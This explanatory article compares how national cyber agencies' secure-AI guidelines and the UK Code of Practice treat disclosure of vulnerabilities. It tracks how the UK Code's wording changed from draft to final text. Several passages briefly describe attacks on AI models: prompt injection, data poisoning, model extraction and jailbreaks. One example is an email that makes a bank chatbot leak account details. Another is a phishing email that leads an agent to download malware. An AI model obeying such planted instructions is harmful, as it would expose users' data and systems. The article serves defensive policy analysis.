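# Secure AI development guidelines from national cyber agencies and what they say about disclosing vulnerabilities

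## What are these documents, and what does it mean to disclose a vulnerability in an AI system?

Since 2023, several national cyber agencies have issued guidance on building and running AI systems so that attackers cannot easily subvert them. The first of the four main texts is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2023. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in 2024. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in 2025, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, the same year.

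These documents mostly cover work an organisation does on its own, such as training staff, vetting suppliers, protecting training data and keeping logs. Each also has a short item about researchers and users outside the organisation who find a flaw and want to report it. In the UK Code, that item is a single sentence. It can be so short because it relies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice the software industry had already developed.

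A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can exploit to break its security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, the developer fixes it, and the details are published at an agreed time. Waiting for the fix avoids giving attackers a method while every user is still exposed, and publishing the details afterwards gives users more reason to install the fix. ETSI's *The vulnerability disclosure ecosystem* (2024) dates the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), one of the central institutions, to November 1988, when the US defence research agency founded it at Carnegie Mellon University in response to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that had disabled the agency's network that month. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started the CVE list of known flaws in 1999, and an international standard for disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147,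 followed in 2014.

### The path of an ordinary software flaw

React is a free code library, originally from Meta, that many websites use. In late 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported that the part of React that runs on web servers unpacked incoming data unsafely, so a stranger with no account could run their own programs on the server. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) dates the private report to Meta's team to 29 November. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns discovery and reporting to the finder, who reports to the vendor or, if necessary, to a third-party coordinator.

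CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency, the UK's NCSC and bodies from Japan and the Netherlands, sets out the developer's next steps. The developer first acknowledges the report within a set time, such as two to three business days. The agencies recommend keeping these reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or lose track of details. Security staff then triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, assessing how much it could harm the product's users, and deciding how soon to deal with it. Davidson's flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

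Then the developer writes a fix or, failing that, a mitigation such as a configuration change. CISA and its partners advise developers to let the finder check that it works, and to search the product for other mistakes of the same kind. The React team and Vercel, which develops the React framework Next.js, released their patches on 3 December, four days after the report.

The flaw's public identifier, CVE-2025-55182, appeared the same day. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international list that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. This lets software companies, government agencies and system administrators be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, often for their own products. CISA, which sponsors the programme, counted 453 of these authorities when it denied reports that a lack of funding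 had put the list at risk. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) reproduces the record for the React flaw, which gives the affected packages and versions, the severity score and a two-sentence description. Meta assigned the number, which it had reserved in August, months before Davidson's report. A developer that is not a numbering authority can ask MITRE for a number, and MITRE will also consider a request from the finder if the developer refuses to ask or does not respond.

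Users mostly learn of a flaw from a security advisory, a published notice that describes the flaw, whom it affects and what to do about it. The developer normally issues one, and public bodies often add their own. CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU's institutions, listed the vulnerable React packages and other products that might be vulnerable because they included those packages, and told readers to update to version 19.0.1, 19.1.2 or 19.2.1. According to Davidson, administrators had about 30 hours after the announcement to install the fix before working attack code was circulating for anyone to copy.

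Some developers are slower, and some never reply. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can then take over contacting the developer. It generally aims to publish the flaw 45 days after its first contact attempt, or sooner if there is significant evidence that someone is already exploiting it. CISA and other national bodies also act as coordinators, a role that is most useful when one flaw affects many companies' products.

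### When the flaw lies in a model

An AI system is partly ordinary software, and developers can handle flaws in that part the same way. For instance, the NCSC and its partners warn that a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can contain code that runs on the machine that loads it. A developer can patch the loading program and request a CVE number.

Other attacks target the model itself. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupt examples in a model's training data to change how it later behaves. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy.

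The React flaw was in code that a person had written, so another person could find the faulty passage and rewrite it. A machine-learning model has no such passage because, under the NCSC's definition, the software picks up patterns in data without a human having to program the rules. A model's tendency to obey a planted instruction is somewhere in its weights, and it probably comes from the same training that makes the model obey legitimate ones. Further training may only make the attack work less often, and it may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. For that reason, the NCSC advises developers to treat major updates like new versions and test them accordingly.

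So developers often add safeguards around the model rather than fix the model itself. To reduce the harm from prompt injection, they can limit what the system can do after a successful attack, such as which files it can change. To make extraction harder, they can cap the rate of queries, an example the UK government gives. Extraction is an unusual flaw because the model is only answering questions, as its developer intended.

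When training data is poisoned, it may be unclear whose flaw it is. If someone reports that a public web page contained poisoned text, every developer who used that page for training has to find out whether its own model was trained on the poisoned text. The UK government expects poisoning to be discovered after training, "if at all", and recommends that developers record the source of such data and the date they collected it so that they can check these reports.

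The Code also covers flaws that cannot be fixed. Developers are to supply patches "where possible", have contingency plans for when they cannot provide an update, and tell the organisations that run their systems about threats they cannot resolve. In these cases, disclosure provides a warning and advice but does not lead to a fix.

The word "vulnerability" is also harder to apply to AI models. ETSI's 2024 survey collects six definitions. One, "security defect or bug", fits the React flaw but hardly fits a model that obeys a planted instruction. Another, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, covers any product behaviour that violates an explicit or implicit security policy, which would include the model's behaviour. A safeguard bypass or jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safety measures should prevent, is even harder to classify. CISA's 2026 guide covers software and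 online services in general and has no separate provision for AI models, so a developer who follows it must work out alone what triage or a CVE number means for a learned behaviour.

### The documents in order

| Date | Document | Issuer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | NCSC and CISA, with 21 partner bodies | The agencies' earlier "secure by design" principles for software |
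| October 2024 | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, with a Companion Guide | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Close in outline to the 2023 Guidelines |
| January 2025 | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | The 2023 Guidelines |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223, a technical specification | ETSI | The UK Code |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223, a European Standard | ETSI | TS 104 223 |

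Agencies from 18 countries, including Singapore, signed the 2023 Guidelines, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the text. Singapore's agency issued its own Guidelines eleven months later, and some of the headings match the earlier ones nearly word for word. Both texts, for example, have an item on the "security benefits and trade-offs" of choosing a model. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) describes the Companion Guide, by contrast, as a community-driven resource, which gathers practical controls from industry and academia without prescribing any of them.

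The UK government states that its Code builds on the 2023 Guidelines, and it intended from the outset to use the Code to help create a global standard at ETSI. The European Standard follows the Code so closely that its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code". The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* also lists Singapore's Guidelines among its references.

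### Who has to act, and how firmly

A disclosure duty falls on whoever the document addresses, and the agencies chose different addressees.

The NCSC and CISA wrote for providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. This includes both a model's maker and a company that builds its product on that model. The UK government's Code divides the role into Developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, and System Operators, who embed or deploy one. ETSI kept this division. An organisation can be both, and the disclosure provision applies to both roles. The Code probably doesn't cover companies that only resell other people's models, or academics whose systems won't be deployed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote for system owners, meaning organisations that are adopting, or considering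 adopting, an AI system.

Suppose a bank adapts an AI company's language model into a chatbot for its customers, and a customer discovers that pasting in a certain email makes the chatbot reveal account details. Under the 2023 Guidelines, both firms are providers, the AI company of the model and the bank of the chatbot. Under the UK Code, the AI company is a Developer, while the bank is both a System Operator and, because it adapted the model, a Developer. Singapore's Guidelines apply to the bank as system owner, but to the AI company only if it adopts AI systems itself. The bank, however, may be unable to change the part of the model that the attack exploits.

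In standards language, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone claiming to comply, and "should" marks a recommendation. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", which means that adopting the Code is optional, but an organisation that claims to follow it has to meet every "shall". ETSI uses the same two words and bans "must" from its documents except in direct citation. Both the Code and the ETSI text use "shall" in their disclosure provision.

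Singapore's equivalent provision uses "should", and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore expressly calls its guidelines not mandatory. The NCSC and CISA used neither verb in theirs. They described what a well-run provider does, in sentences that begin with "You", which makes it hard to say when a provider has fallen short.

### What to look for in each text

Three elements of disclosure are worth looking for in each document: intake, a published policy, and coordination with authorities.

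Vulnerability intake is the set of contact points and procedures an organisation uses to receive, acknowledge and sort reports of flaws. Without it, someone in Davidson's position who finds a flaw has nobody to report it to.

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of how to report a flaw to an organisation, what testing the organisation permits and what response to expect. CISA and its partners want it to include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. Without that promise, a cautious researcher may prefer not to report a flaw, even if the organisation handles reports efficiently.

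Coordination with authorities means involving a national cyber agency or a similar body. That body might pass on a report that a developer has ignored, bring together developers whose products share a weakness, or publish its own advisory.

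## What do the 2023 NCSC–CISA guidelines ask of AI providers when someone finds a flaw?

The 2023 Guidelines cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Nearly all the advice on flaws that outsiders report is in the last item of the last stage, "Collect and share lessons learned". In its four sentences, the NCSC and CISA cover receiving reports and publishing details. They do not mention a disclosure policy, and they mention governments only among the groups with which a provider shares good practice.

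### The four sentences

In the first sentence, the provider takes part in information-sharing communities and works with industry, academia and governments to share best practice "as appropriate". The agencies don't name any community, and sharing best practice is different from reporting a specific flaw. An AI company could follow this sentence by sending an engineer to an industry forum on testing for prompt injection, without telling the forum about a flaw in its own product.

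The second sentence first asks for "open lines of communication for feedback regarding system security", both inside and outside the organisation. In practice, a provider would need an address that outsiders can find, somebody who reads what arrives there, and a way for its own employees to raise a problem. The agencies seem to have adapted this wording from earlier advice on ordinary software. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the April 2023 version of the agencies' "Secure by Design" paper, recommends that executives keep an open line for feedback on product security, for example from employees and customers. That origin may explain the loose word "feedback", which covers both a customer's complaint about weak default settings and a researcher's proof that a chatbot leaks account details. The proof needs faster and more expert handling, but the Guidelines have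 no separate route for it.

The same sentence also calls for providers to give security researchers consent "to research and report vulnerabilities". This is probably the most valuable part of the item for a finder, because probing a system without permission may be illegal. In their 2026 disclosure guide, CISA and its partners name two US laws that may apply, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

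To satisfy the consent clause, a provider has to give permission where researchers can find it, which in practice means a public page. The agencies did not define the scope of that consent, so it could cover every product or only one, and extend to the whole public or to a few invited testers. On a literal reading, a provider that invites three university laboratories to test its model has complied. The agencies also did not add a safe harbour.

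A provider can also only permit tests of what it controls. The NCSC and CISA wrote the guidelines mainly for providers who use a hosted model or an external API, a connection that lets one company's software call another's. If a bank's chatbot runs on a model hosted by an AI company, the bank can allow researchers to attack the chatbot, but every attack also sends hostile text to the AI company's servers, and the bank can't consent to that on the AI company's behalf.

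Under the third sentence, the provider escalates issues to the wider community "when needed", for example by publishing bulletins (security advisories) in response to vulnerability disclosures. So a provider would publish one after receiving a valid report that its customers need to act on. But the provider decides when this is needed, and a company with an embarrassing flaw has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. The example also covers only flaws that somebody has disclosed. The general duty to escalate might still apply to flaws the provider's own staff find, but the agencies don't say so.

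In the last sentence, the provider acts to mitigate and remediate issues "quickly and appropriately". Including mitigation is sensible for AI, since some flaws in models have no fix. The sentence gives no deadline, so "quickly" could mean two days or two months.

Speed also conflicts with the guidelines' item on updates. The agencies want automatic updates by default, but because an update can change a model's behaviour, they also want providers to help users evaluate changes. Their examples include preview access and versioned APIs, which let a customer choose which version of a model to use. A business can then keep the old version, including its flaw, until it has tested the new one. The agencies give no guidance on how long a provider should leave a flawed version available.

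### "Common vulnerability enumeration"

According to the third sentence, bulletins include "detailed and complete common vulnerability enumeration". This is not a standard term. The drafters seem to have combined the names of two lists, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration).

A CVE number identifies one flaw in particular products, while a CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind it. For instance, CVE-2025-55182 is the React flaw, which comes from unpacking untrusted data without proper checks. That kind of mistake is CWE-502, and many flaws in unrelated products share it. A CVE record has a field for the CWE number, so a full record contains both.

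The Guidelines most likely ask for a complete CVE record with the type of weakness filled in. They cite the October 2023 edition of "Secure by Design", in which CISA and its partners ask manufacturers to publish flaws as CVE entries "that are correct and complete". This matters especially for the CWE field, they add, because it identifies the root cause. The April edition made the same request under "CVE completeness". The Guidelines repeat the word "complete" and also use "enumeration", which is part of CWE's name but not CVE's.

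A provider that misreads the phrase would publish something less useful. It might issue a number and a one-line description without the cause, thinking the phrase means only CVE. If it thinks the phrase means only CWE, it might announce that it had fixed a prompt injection flaw without making clear to customers which product and version it meant.

The agencies want the root causes of flaws recorded so that the industry can see which kinds of mistake recur and manufacturers can eliminate a whole class at once. Their example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. A company with many such flaws could publish an analysis of them and switch to web tools that prevent the mistake. CISA and its partners also warn against holding a high number of CVEs against a company, since it can indicate thorough testing. This advice is harder to apply to a flaw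 in a model, because the provider may know that a planted instruction works without knowing why.

### Duties elsewhere in the text

The agencies use firmer language in the introduction than in the disclosure item, writing that a company that supplies an AI component "should take responsibility" for the security of the people and firms that rely on it. They reason that these users, including companies that build on somebody else's model, usually can't see into the component or lack the expertise to judge it. They say a provider that can't mitigate a risk should tell these users what risks they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on using the component securely.

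This may matter more for flaws in models than the sentence on bulletins, because it isn't qualified by "when needed" and it applies specifically when there is no fix. Suppose the AI company confirms that a certain email makes the bank's chatbot reveal account details, and finds that it cannot train the behaviour away. It should then warn the bank and suggest a safer set-up, such as keeping account data away from any chatbot session that reads outside text. But the warning only has to reach users of the component, so a company still deciding whether to buy the model, or the researcher who found the flaw, might never hear of it.

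In their item on incident management, the guidelines also ask providers to give customers and users high-quality audit logs "at no extra charge". Once the bank knows about the flaw, it needs a record of what people pasted into the chatbot and what came back to find out whether anyone has already used the flaw. In "Secure by Design", CISA and its partners also ask for products to log security events by default, since many customers don't see the value of logs until after an incident.

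The Guidelines also ask providers to be clear with users about known limitations and potential failure modes when releasing a system. This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation that providers protect internal assessments, including information about unsafe capabilities and failure modes. The agencies note that access to some protected assets helps attackers. Both recommendations apply to a collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and the Guidelines give no rule for choosing between them.

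In "Secure by Design", the agencies dismissed the fear of handing attackers a roadmap, writing that attackers are "doing just fine without such roadmaps". That argument is easier to accept for ordinary software, whose users can install a fix, than for a model flaw that has no fix.

### What the agencies left out

The Guidelines do not require providers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. They set no deadlines for acknowledging a report, fixing the flaw or publishing the details. They also do not name a government authority for providers to contact about a serious flaw, or for researchers to contact when their reports go unanswered.

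The missing policy is the most surprising of these, because the same lead agencies had asked for one a month earlier. In the October edition of "Secure by Design", CISA, the NCSC and their partners asked manufacturers to publish a policy that authorises testing of all their products, offers legal safe harbour and allows public disclosure after a set period. According to the edition hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the paper also applies to makers of AI systems and models.

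The NCSC and CISA urge providers to follow the "secure by design" principles and to read the Guidelines alongside established security practice, so the Guidelines arguably did not need to repeat the request for a disclosure policy. But the Guidelines reduce those principles to three short points, on taking ownership of customers' security, on transparency and on leadership. Readers find the request only if they follow the reference to the longer paper. In that paper, the agencies also warned that some practices "may need modification" for AI. They didn't specify which ones, so an AI provider cannot be certain that the advice on disclosure applies unchanged.

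### How much weight the text carries

The disclosure item describes what a provider does ("You maintain open lines", "You take action"), so a provider can compare itself with the description and see what is missing. The same wording can suit both a large AI laboratory and a small firm that rents a model. The NCSC and CISA accept that not every guideline will apply directly to every organisation.

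The disadvantage is that the guidelines give every recommendation the same force. Consent for researchers ranks no higher than sharing best practice, although some researchers will not test without consent. A provider could leave a report unread for a month and still claim to maintain open lines of communication. The UK government chose the firmer "shall" when it reused the material in its Code.

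The 2023 text doesn't say how binding the item is, so readers have to decide for themselves, and they may do so unevenly. *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, a client summary by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, rewrites the item as "should" sentences. It says providers should publish vulnerability information but drops the qualifier "when needed", limits the open lines of communication to "within organizations", and omits the consent for outside researchers. A client who relied on the summary would expect a stricter duty to publish than the agencies wrote and would not know about the duty towards researchers.

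Davis Wright Tremaine also describes how the Guidelines could gain some legal effect even though they aren't binding. Many US state and federal laws require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, and nobody has settled what those words mean for AI. A regulator could treat the Guidelines as the baseline. Specific items, such as free audit logs, would be more useful for that purpose than the phrase "quickly and appropriately".

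The Guidelines carry political weight because 23 agencies from 18 countries signed them, including the NCSC and CISA. The signatories include agencies from every G7 country, Chile, Nigeria, Israel and South Korea, as well as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

CISA also gives 23 organisations, but the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists 22 because it leaves out Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The law firm's headline suggests 19 countries, since it adds "17 other countries" to the US and the UK, but the NCSC had counted 17 countries other than the UK, including the US.

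Eleven AI and technology companies contributed to the text: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. Meta and Amazon are not on the list. The other contributors were research bodies, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, so the drafters had access to expertise in disclosure. The document records only that these organisations helped to develop it, and contains no promise from any of the companies to follow it.

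### Later guidance from the same agencies

Claire W promised in the NCSC's launch blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, that the NCSC and CISA would review the Guidelines regularly. More detailed advice has since come in separate documents, and the detailed advice on disclosure is in those that are not about AI.

In April 2024, seven of the agencies followed up with the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which was meant to expand the Guidelines' deployment and operation stages for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* does not expand the disclosure item, although that item belongs to the operation stage. It advises these organisations to hire outside experts to test a system before it goes live, which is useful but doesn't help a stranger who finds a flaw afterwards. It comes closest to disclosure in a passage on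 third-party data, which cites two of CISA's general security goals, one for contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and one for contracts that require them to disclose vulnerabilities. It also lists government contacts, mostly for reporting incidents.

CISA asked more of software companies in general. Its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which is voluntary and has no legal force, sets signatories the goal of publishing a disclosure policy within a year. The policy would authorise testing by members of the public, promise no legal action against people who follow it in good faith, provide a clear reporting channel and allow publication of the flaws. Signatories would also fill in the CWE field of their CVE records accurately, a request the Guidelines had garbled. A company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried.

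In May 2026, agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents, systems that plan and act without a person approving each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it. For instance, an attacker could hide instructions in a phishing email and get an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* includes layered defences and strict access controls among its best practices.

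The general guide that CISA, the NCSC and their partners published in July 2026 goes furthest on disclosure and covers all three gaps in the Guidelines.

| | 2023 Guidelines | July 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Open lines for feedback | A dedicated channel, with a reply in, for example, two to three business days |
| Disclosure policy | None | On the supplier's website, open to the public |
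| Permission to test | Consent, with no stated scope | The widest scope possible, with a list of prohibited activities |
| Legal protection | None | Safe harbour, with sample wording |
| Time to fix and publish | "Quickly and appropriately" | Time frames that the supplier sets in its policy |
| Identifying the flaw | "Common vulnerability enumeration" | A CVE record with root cause and severity, including for flaws the supplier finds itself |
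| Authorities | Partners in sharing best practice | Named bodies, which can also coordinate a disclosure |

CISA and its partners also narrow the discretion that "when needed" gave suppliers. They tell suppliers not to impose blanket non-disclosure agreements on researchers, and not to fix flaws silently by leaving them out of the release notes. Users are less likely to install an update if they don't know that it fixes a security flaw. The agencies also argue against long delays before publication, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and because a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it.

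The guide has no provisions for AI, but a company that offers a chatbot over the internet is presumably an online service provider, so the advice should apply to most large AI developers. Some of it suits AI models poorly, however. CISA and its partners suggest that a policy might prohibit "repeatedly accessing the system", among other activities. That limit is reasonable for a bank's database, where one successful entry proves the flaw. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a researcher often has to repeat an attack many times to show that it works reliably. An AI developer that copied the list unchanged could inadvertently ban ordinary testing of its model. When it announced the guide, the NSA (2026) recommended adapting disclosure practices to "emerging challenges and technologies", but it left that work to suppliers.

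## What does the UK Code of Practice require, and what was dropped from the draft?

The UK government's Code of Practice, published fourteen months after the 2023 Guidelines, added a requirement they lacked. Under provision 6.4, which is one sentence long, Developers and System Operators shall "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". The Code's glossary explains terms such as data poisoning and system prompt but not vulnerability or disclosure policy, so organisations have to work out their duties from that sentence alone.

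### The wording of provision 6.4

The Code is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions bind only organisations that claim to follow it, but it can also affect their suppliers. Under provision 2.7, an organisation that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence and should make sure that the provider follows the Code too. A bank following this provision would ask its AI supplier for a disclosure policy before signing a contract. The bank would have to decide for itself whether the policy complies, because the UK government left methods of verifying compliance out of its Implementation Guide, on the grounds that standards bodies have their own process for writing them.

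Because companies must "publish" the policy, anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has one, whereas staff training and threat modelling happen out of public view. Companies must also "implement" the policy, which means it has to work in practice. A page with an email address that nobody monitors would not meet the provision, although a researcher could discover this only by sending a report and waiting.

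The Code doesn't specify what the policy should contain. A company could arguably comply by publishing a clear, easily found page that gives an email address and forbids all testing. Here the Code is weaker than the 2023 Guidelines, in which the agencies asked providers to give security researchers consent to look for flaws. The government left that request out of both the draft and the final Code.

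In *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Booth and Woolslayer interpret provision 6.4 more broadly, as requiring a vulnerability disclosure programme. They work for HackerOne, a security company that sells such programmes. A programme normally includes people who sort the reports and follow them up. The word "implement" in the provision gives this interpretation some support, but the government wrote "policy", not "programme".

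The duty also falls on System Operators. The scenarios in the Implementation Guide include a small online shop and a local council whose chatbot handles planning applications, and each would need a policy. This helps people who find flaws, because they often know who runs the chatbot but not whose model it uses. The customer who gets account details out of the bank's chatbot can report the flaw to the bank.

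The bank may then need the AI company to fix the model, but the Code has no provision for an operator to pass a report up to the Developer. The nearest provisions are recommendations that operators obtain assurance that outside firms can address the risks those firms are responsible for, and that contracts with cloud services support compliance with the rest of Principle 6. The two companies' policies may also conflict, with only one permitting tests.

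### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft of the Code for comment in May 2024, in its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. Under provision 6.3 of the draft, Developers and System Operators were to publish "an effective vulnerability disclosure process" and put it into practice. The purpose was to encourage transparency and an "open culture" inside each organisation.

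The duty to publish was there from the start, but DSIT replaced "process" with "policy" and "effective" with "clear and accessible". A process is what staff do when a report arrives, and its effectiveness depends on results, such as how many flaws the organisation fixes. A reader can judge whether a policy is clear and accessible by looking at it, so the final wording is easier to check and to satisfy. DSIT gave no reason for the change and recorded only that the provision had a new number. It doesn't seem to have rejected the old wording, because four months later it asked software companies for "an effective vulnerability disclosure process" in its *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025).

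The larger change concerns flaws that a Developer cannot fix. Under draft provision 11.2.1, Developers who couldn't provide an update were to have "mechanisms for escalating issues to the wider community", particularly customers and other Developers. A note to the provision suggested they could publish bulletins in response to vulnerability disclosures, and repeated the 2023 Guidelines' muddled request for "common vulnerability enumeration".

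Even this provision was modest, since it required Developers to have a way of escalating an issue but did not specify when they had to use it, and DSIT defined "could" as indicating only a possibility. Still, it was the only provision in the draft that had Developers warn people other than their own operators and users.

Provision 11.1.1 of the final Code replaces the draft provision. It says Developers shall have "mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate security risks", particularly where they cannot provide updates. It omits the draft's references to the wider community, other Developers and public bulletins. The phrase "security bulletins" now appears only in provision 1.2.1, as one way for an organisation to inform its own staff about new threats.

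The Implementation Guide confirms how much the meaning of 11.1.1 changed. It interprets the provision as a call for compensating controls, such as limiting query rates, keeping more detailed logs or isolating the system from the rest of the network. Its examples all involve old software that cannot be upgraded, such as a chatbot tied to an outdated customer database. None involves a model whose newest version has a flaw that nobody knows how to remove, which is the case where a warning would matter most.

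DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) contains two possible reasons for the change. DSIT "scaled back slightly" the whole of Principle 11 because other parts of the Code already covered security updates. It also refined draft 11.2.1 to provide "further clarity" on what it expected of Developers who could not supply an update.

Neither reason explains the removal of escalation well. Replacing a warning about a flaw with a plan for containing it changes the duty rather than clarifying it. Repetition better explains the change for customers, whom provision 3.2 partly covers, but no other provision covers Developers warning other Developers. Respondents also applied little pressure, since fewer than 15% of those who commented on Principle 11 suggested changes to 11.2.1. DSIT did not record what they wanted.

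Worries about legal liability may have contributed to the change to 11.2.1. When DSIT published the draft, it said "potential liability concerns" were one reason it had rejected a form on which AI developers would tell customers how they had secured a product. Admitting to an unfixable flaw in a public bulletin could raise the same concerns, but DSIT did not give this as its reason for the change.

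Under the draft, the AI company in the bank example would have needed a channel for telling rival companies, whose models might be vulnerable to the same malicious email. Under the final Code, the company warns the bank and puts safeguards around the model. Its rivals may not learn of the flaw until the researcher publishes it or an attacker uses the email against their models.

Part of the dropped duty still appears in the Software Security Code. The government describes the AI Code as an addendum to that code, in which DSIT asks software companies to report vulnerabilities "to relevant parties where appropriate". Relevant parties are outsiders who would benefit from knowing about the flaw, such as vulnerability databases, customers, regulators and supply chains. An AI company that follows both codes would therefore have to consider whom to tell, but it decides for itself, after a risk assessment,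 when a report is appropriate. However, DSIT wrote the Software Security Code for software supplied to business customers, so it may not cover a company that offers a chatbot only to the public.

### How news of a flaw travels under the Code

Provision 6.4 covers vulnerability reports from outside the organisation. Several other provisions determine who else is told about a vulnerability, and DSIT changed most of them after the consultation.

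| Provision | Who does what | Force | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 | Organisations encourage employees to report security risks | Should | New |
| 3.2 | Developers tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators tell End-users | Shall | The draft had the warning go to both groups directly |
| 9.2.1 | Developers and operators use independent security testers | Should | The draft preferred external testers "where possible" |
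| 10.3 | Developers and operators help End-users and Affected Entities during and after an incident | Should | The draft gave this task to Developers alone |
| 11.1 | Developers provide updates and notify operators, who deliver them to End-users | Shall | The draft had Developers notify both groups |

DSIT strengthened one part of provision 3.2 by recommending that the warning describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do. But it also changed the provision so that the AI company warns the bank and the bank warns its customers. If the bank doesn't warn them, it breaches the Code, but the AI company has still complied with the provision even though the customers don't know about the risk.

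Provision 10.2.2 requires operators to proactively tell End-users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly, so an operator that installed a fix without telling its users would not comply. But the explanation does not have to include an identifier or a description of the flaw, so it may be of little use to a security team trying to find out whether anyone had already exploited the flaw.

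DSIT added provision 2.5.1 because of feedback from respondents. It may partly replace the "open culture" wording in the draft disclosure provision, but it is a recommendation, whereas an open culture was the purpose of a requirement in the draft. Organisations should also "ensure appropriate safeguards are in place", but it isn't clear whether these safeguards protect the AI system or the employee who reports a problem with it. Protecting the employee would be more valuable to an engineer whose manager wants to release a product on time. The provision sits under an item about whether a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data, which doesn't settle which meaning was intended.

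Under provision 9.2.1, the organisation chooses its independent testers and decides what they examine. They may find flaws before release, but outsiders still need a way to report the flaws they find. Developers should share the test findings with System Operators, but the Code doesn't ask them to publish the findings. Booth and Woolslayer describe independent validation as a requirement, although the provision uses "should". DSIT had cut back this part of the draft, including a recommendation for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Some respondents had found the draft too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

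Help after an incident comes too late to prevent harm, but it may be how victims first learn of a flaw. Provision 10.3 extends this help to Affected Entities. The government defines these as people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect, which presumably means those affected indirectly, such as someone whose details appear in a bank customer's leaked messages. The organisation should set out the process in its contracts with End-users, but an Affected Entity may have no contract with anyone involved.

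### Who falls outside

After the consultation, DSIT added the exclusion for academics with undeployed systems, so a doctoral student does not have to write a disclosure policy for an experiment. If a company later builds the student's model into a product, the company becomes responsible as a Developer or System Operator. However, the student, who understands the model best, may have no channel for receiving reports about it.

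The draft excluded resellers outright. The final version says they are "not likely to be in scope", so it could still cover a reseller that also adapts or installs what it sells. The exclusion matters less for disclosure because the Software Security Code covers resellers, and under that code they too should have a published disclosure process.

The Code covers Data Custodians, the organisations that control the data an AI system uses, but provision 6.4 does not require them to have a disclosure policy unless they are also Developers or System Operators. Someone who finds malicious entries in a widely used training dataset can report them to each Developer that trained on it, if they can identify those Developers. But the Data Custodian, which could remove the entries for everyone, may not have a disclosure policy.

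The Code covers open-source models. DSIT extended the definition of a Developer to anyone who adapts a model, to reflect the open-source market. The definition includes individuals, so a person who retrains a free model at home and releases it for others to use is a Developer. The government accepts that some provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models and refers readers to the Implementation Guide. In the guide, limits on API use do not apply to a small organisation that releases its model openly, but the disclosure policy does.

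Releasing a model openly makes the later steps harder, because its developer can't replace the copies people have downloaded and may not know who has them. Information meant to pass from Developer to operator to user may therefore not reach the operator. The guide suggests announcing updates on community forums, but these announcements reach only people who read the forums. The Software Security Code is more lenient with open-source developers. In it, DSIT says they have "no formal commitment" to the people who use their code, and it leaves the risks to those users. Someone who releases both a free model and the free program that runs it could therefore need to publish a disclosure policy for the model but not for the program.

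### The argument over detail and compulsion

DSIT consulted from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 102 respondents who answered the question on Principle 6, 87% supported including it and 6% opposed it. This is weak evidence of support for the disclosure provision itself, because respondents gave one answer for the whole principle, which also covered access controls, separate development environments and incident planning.

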